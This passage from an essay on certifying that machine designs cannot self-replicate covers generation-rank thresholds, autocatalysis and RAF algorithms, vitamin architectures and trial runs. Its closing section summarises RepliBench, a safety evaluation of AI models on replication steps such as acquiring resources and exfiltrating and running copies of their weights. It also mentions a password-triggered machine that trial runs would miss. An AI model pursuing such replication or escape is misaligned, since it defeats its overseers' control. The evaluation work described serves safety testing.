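Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, ask what a machine needs to avoid the same decline, so that its descendants keep its ability to reproduce. They give each entity a generation rank and prove that in most cases this rank falls, strictly and irreversibly, from parent to descendant. An entity can avoid the decline if and only if its rank meets a certain threshold, which they name after von Neumann. From this threshold they derive the minimum information needed to specify an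 entity that can avoid the decline, and the shortest description of one in a given language.

One simple number that behaves this way is the length of the longest line of descent a machine can start. If a machine's longest possible line has five generations, its offspring can start a line of at most four. A machine can have offspring with no such limit only if it has none itself.

Kabamba and colleagues apply the theory to a simulated robot arm that moves in a plane and assembles another arm from components. Reproduction succeeds if every component ends up within a set tolerance of its proper place. Because of the arm's geometry, errors can grow from one generation to the next until reproduction fails. If, for example, the tolerance is 1 millimetre, the first copy is off by 0.1 millimetres and the error doubles each generation, the fourth generation is off by 0.8 millimetres and still passes,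 but the fifth is off by 1.6 and fails. When the arm could sense and correct its errors, it reproduced successfully. The computed thresholds agreed with the simulation both with and without this correction.

An inspector's ranking shows that a design never gets a copy, but a low generation rank shows only that a line of descent will end. If each arm in my example built ten others, the four good generations would total 11,110 arms. An inspector who cleared the arm because its errors accumulate would also have to make sure that nobody ever gave it a camera, since a camera could stop the errors from accumulating.

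### Autocatalysis

Chemists have a test that uses quantities instead of ranks. *Autocatalysis* is a set of processes that together increase the amount of every member of a set of substances or machines that the processes need. Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026) note in *Enumeration of Autocatalytic Subsystems in Large Chemical Reaction Networks* that self-replication is a special case of autocatalysis. If a network contains no autocatalysis, nothing in it should be able to replicate.

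Take two reactions, where F is a food that the environment supplies:

A + F → B

B + F → 2A

The *stoichiometric matrix* records how much of each substance a reaction makes, minus what it uses up. Food is left out, since there is always enough:

| | A + F → B | B + F → 2A |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | −1 | +2 |
| **B** | +1 | −1 |

Blokhuis, Lacoste and Nghe (2020), in *Universal motifs and the diversity of autocatalytic systems*, call such a network autocatalytic if it contains a set of substances and reactions that meets two conditions:

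1. Every reaction uses up at least one member of the set and makes at least one.
2. Some combination of the reactions increases the amount of every member.

If the first reaction runs x times and the second y times, A changes by 2y − x and B by x − y. Both are positive when x lies between y and 2y, for example when x = 3 and y = 2. A single A then goes through the following stages, with one unit of food at each arrow:

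A → B → 2A → A + B → 2B → 2A + B

The result is one more A and one more B than at the start. The formose reaction, which makes sugars, contains a cycle of this form. A molecule with two carbon atoms gains a third and then a fourth, then splits into two molecules with two carbon atoms each.

An equivalent form of the second condition is more useful for clearing designs. The condition holds unless there is a conserved quantity, meaning a way to give the members weights, none negative and not all zero, so that no reaction changes the total weight. If we remove the second reaction, the first turns each A into one B, so the number of As plus the number of Bs never changes, and ten As give at most ten Bs. If we remove the first reaction instead, the second turns each B into two As, so ten Bs become twenty As and the process stops. The number of members grows, but the total weight stays constant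 if each B counts double.

This arithmetic applies to more than molecules. Let A be a robot, F half a kit of parts, and B a robot holding a half-finished copy. The first reaction starts a copy and the second completes it. The matrix is the same whether the robot works from a tape, inspects its own body or follows a radio signal. The copying has to be written in two steps, because a single step, A + 2F → 2A, would put a single +1 in the matrix, as if robots came from parts alone. Blokhuis and colleagues avoid this by not allowing a substance on both sides of a reaction.

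The test clears a design D if the network of all processes possible in the environment contains no such set. The test is sound if the list of processes is complete and the supplies alone cannot produce a D. To see why, suppose that D can replicate, so that one D and enough supplies can turn into two. List D and all the intermediate products that supplies alone cannot produce, and ignore any step that makes nothing on the list. Each remaining step also uses up something on the list, because otherwise supplies alone could have made its product, so the first condition holds. For the second, run the whole copying process many times. Then, for each intermediate product, run it once more and stop when that product exists. Each of these partial runs uses up at most one D, so with enough full runs beforehand, there is more of everything on the list than at the start. The network therefore contains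 an autocatalytic set, and the test does not clear D.

### False alarms from slow or leaky networks

A network can satisfy both conditions and still die out, because autocatalysts may break down before they multiply. Blokhuis and colleagues cite an earlier result for simple cycles like the one above. If an A either becomes two As or disappears, growth is possible only when the chance of doubling is at least one half. With two steps that each succeed 70% of the time, the chance is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the line will die out. The test refuses it anyway, and this is a false alarm. At 80% per step the chance is 0.64 and the line can grow. Even then, a single A dies out with probability P, where

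P = 0.36 + 0.64P²

The smaller solution, about 0.56, is the right one. A single A will therefore fail more often than not, but a hundred are almost certain to leave survivors.

An inspector could try to avoid such false alarms by testing for actual growth. Nandan, Nghe and Unterberger (2026), in *Autocatalytic cores in the diluted regime*, distinguish networks whose arithmetic permits growth from those that do grow exponentially from very low concentrations. When everything is so dilute that two autocatalysts hardly ever meet, and breakdown is slow enough, a network will grow this way if every substance can lead to every other and at least one reaction has several products. This criterion doesn't depend on reaction rates.

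The criterion suits the first few molecules in an ocean, but it would be risky for machines because it ignores any process that needs two members of the set at once. Laing's pair of machines, where an active one reads a passive one, needs this, and so does any design that takes two robots to lift a third. A test that assumed dilution would clear these designs, even though someone might deliver a dozen machines together.

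### An algorithm for self-sustaining sets

Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel developed a fast test for a related property. In their framework, inspired by Stuart Kauffman's work on the origin of life, each reaction has one or more possible catalysts, which speed it up without being consumed. A set of reactions is a *RAF*, short for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated set", if each reaction has a catalyst that is either in the food or a product of the set, and if the set can make all its ingredients from the food.

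The algorithm, as *Algorithms for detecting and analysing autocatalytic sets* describes it, starts with all the reactions and repeats two steps until nothing changes:

1. Find everything that the remaining reactions can make from the food, ignoring catalysts.
2. Delete every reaction that lacks an ingredient, or has no catalyst, among the things found.

Suppose the food consists of steel and wire, and there are four processes:

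| Process | Catalyst |
|---|---|
| Steel → frame | Robot |
| Wire → motor | Robot |
| Frame + motor → robot | Robot |
| Steel → spoon | Press |

On the first pass, the algorithm finds that frames, motors, robots and spoons are obtainable but a press is not, so it deletes the spoon process. The second pass deletes nothing, so the three remaining robot processes are a RAF. If nobody can make motors from wire, the algorithm finds that only frames and spoons are obtainable. Neither a robot nor a press is available, so it deletes everything.

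The algorithm never deletes a reaction that belongs to a RAF, because the other reactions in the RAF keep its ingredients and catalyst obtainable. Any reactions that remain therefore form the largest RAF, and if none remain, the network has no RAF. Every pass but the last deletes at least one reaction, so a network of a thousand reactions needs at most 1,001 passes. *Autocatalytic sets and boundaries* describes the running time as polynomial.

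The algorithm ignores catalysts in its first step, which in effect lets the first robot appear without a robot to build it. Chemists justify this because a reaction can usually happen slowly without its catalyst. Robots do not form from wire without a builder, even slowly, but the assumption is right for an inspector, who is asking what will happen once someone supplies the first robot.

An empty result clears a design only if the inspector has written the builders as catalysts. Given A + F → B and B + F → 2A, the algorithm deletes both reactions, since F alone never yields an A. If we write the same process as 2F → A with A as its catalyst, the algorithm finds a RAF. Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis*, acknowledge that some systems count as autocatalytic in one framework but not in the other. They also give an example of a RAF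 in which nothing helps to make itself. One food, x₂, catalyses the change of another food, x₁, into x₃, and x₃ then catalyses the change of x₂ into x₄. A test based on RAFs would reject this system unnecessarily.

Golnik and colleagues prove that such cases are the only exceptions. A RAF always contains autocatalysis in the sense of Blokhuis unless its reactions can run in an order where each reaction's ingredients and catalysts are already present. An inspector can use this result to separate the false alarms from the other RAFs.

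Many real processes need several machines at once, such as a robot and a press. *Self-generating autocatalytic networks* (Huson, Xavier and Steel, 2024) extends the theory to reactions that need several catalysts or none, and gives polynomial-time algorithms for studying minimal RAFs.

Listing every autocatalytic loop is much harder than checking whether a RAF exists. The *Enumeration* paper presents a program, autogato, for networks without explicit catalysts. Earlier tools could handle about 300 substances and reactions. Autogato can list every minimal loop in a model of the core metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, which has 36 substances and 71 reactions. For an organism's whole metabolism, it has to restrict the search, for example to loops of at most ten substances and ten reactions. This is fine for biology, but an inspector can't use a restricted search to rule out replication,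 because the replicating loop might be larger than the limit.

There may also be many loops to break. In *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis*, Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026) found up to 5,000 minimal autocatalytic loops in a single minimal RAF (one that contains no smaller RAF) with about 50 reactions. They also constructed networks with any number of minimal RAFs and only one such loop. If one reaction is removed from a minimal RAF, what remains is no longer a RAF, but loops that do not use that reaction still pass the arithmetic test. The inspector would have to check whether those loops have lost a supply they depend on.

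### Growth without copying

An autocatalytic network can make more of something, but it does not necessarily copy a particular structure. The formose reaction, for example, makes more sugar from sugar, but if someone arranged a few of its molecules in a pattern, the new molecules would not repeat the pattern. Laing's machine passes on its arrangement, including whatever its optional string C contains.

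Whether the matrix reflects this difference depends on what the inspector counts as one substance. If "robot" covers every robot of a certain kind, the matrix shows that robots lead to more robots, though each might differ from its parent. If every possible arrangement has its own row, the matrix can show exact copying, but a C of only 100 binary digits needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows. A sensible inspector would use broad categories and accept more false alarms. For example, a beaker running the formose reaction would fail the test, and so would coal mining and steelmaking, since mines need steel and steelworks need coal.

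The test is still sound when its categories are broad, because if a particular design can replicate, the category that contains it can grow too. Broad categories also protect against replicators that change from copy to copy, which an exact comparison might miss.

### The vitamin architecture

A designer can add a conserved quantity on purpose. In a *vitamin architecture*, the machine depends on a fuel or substance that does not exist in nature. The earlier Foresight guidelines recommend "absolute dependence" on a single artificial fuel or on artificial vitamins. Jacobstein lists the vitamin and broadcast architectures as examples of safe designs, and Freitas and Merkle call them the most notable routes to safe replication.

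As a test, the idea clears a design if every working copy must contain or use up an item that the environment doesn't have in stock and that nothing can make, including the design, the environment and anything the two could build together. The proof is a counting argument. No process increases the number of these items, and each new copy takes at least one, so the machine can make a copy only by giving up items of its own.

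If the parts come from a stock, the same count limits the number of copies. If each machine needs two special chips and a warehouse holds 1,000, there can be at most 500 copies. A machine that doubles every generation would reach that limit in the ninth generation. The inspector might or might not accept 500 machines, but would know the number in advance.

The item limits replication only if it goes into the copy. An irreplaceable spanner that survives the job sets no limit, since it could tighten the bolts of a million machines. The machine must also truly depend on the item. If an ordinary fuel works nearly as well, a small change in the engine may be enough to escape the control, and a self-inspecting machine would pass that change on to its offspring. Inside the factory that supplies the vitamin, the machine replicates as freely as any other.

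This test cannot clear an ordinary steel spoon, because a spoon contains nothing rare. The ranking test clears it easily. An inspector can use both tests and clear any design that passes at least one, since two sound tests applied to the same environment remain sound when combined this way.

### Joining and reading

A design may also be unable to replicate because nothing can assemble a copy. If its frame needs welded joints, and neither the design nor anything in its environment can weld or build a welder, the frame cannot be copied. This test is sound as long as the inspector accounts for parts that join by themselves, as Kriegman's frog cells did. However, it fails to clear many harmless machines, such as a robot that only welds car doors.

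A machine that cannot identify its own parts may still be able to replicate, so a test of reading cannot clear a design the way a test of building can. Von Neumann's cellular machine cannot read its own working body, but it replicates from its tape. The lack of a reader rules out only self-inspection of Laing's kind. To rule out replication, the inspector would also have to show that the machine cannot get the information from anywhere else, which requires the search for descriptions that the building tests were meant to avoid.

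A comparison of the two machines makes the difference clear:

| What is missing | Laing's self-inspecting machine | Von Neumann's machine with a tape |
|---|---|---|
| A type of component that each copy needs | Stops when the loose ones run out | Stops when the loose ones run out |
| Any way to join components | Stops | Stops |
| Any way to read its own body | Stops | Continues |
| A stored description | Continues | Stops |

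In the toy version, where the machine is the string ghjhgk, the simplest control is to withhold k. Each copy needs exactly one k, so 20 loose ks allow at most 20 copies, however well the analyser works. In Laing's system, the surroundings supply all the components, so his machines pass neither this test nor the joining test. They would pass both in a place with no suitable components.

### Trial runs

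The most direct test is to put the design in its environment and wait. If it makes an identical copy, and the copy finds the same supplies, the copy can do what its parent did, so the inspector has proved that the design can replicate. If nothing happens, the inspector has learned much less, because the machine may need more time, another kind of part or a signal it hasn't received.

Repeating the trial helps only with failures that occur by chance. If a machine has a 1% chance of replicating in each trial, it has about a 5% chance of not replicating in any of 300 trials. A machine that its designer has programmed to wait for a password won't replicate in any number of trials unless an inspector happens to type the password.

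Researchers nevertheless usually study whether AI systems can replicate by running trials, because nobody can yet list everything such a system could do with a computer. In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute divided the problem into four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), getting the copy to run on another computer, and keeping it running. The tests consisted of 86 tasks in 20 families. The institute tested five models and concluded that they did not pose a credible threat of self-replication at the time, although they could do many of the tasks involved.

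The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts will meet it slightly more than half the time. But it is reasonable for a safety test, because a system that can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once.

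*RepliBench* tests the steps separately, so even a perfect score would not prove that a model could carry out the whole sequence. A model with a low score might still succeed with better tools, more attempts or human help. The results apply to models from early 2025 and earlier, and newer ones are considerably more capable. The benchmark can show that models are getting closer to replication, but it cannot rule out replication by a system, as a valid ranking can for a factory.
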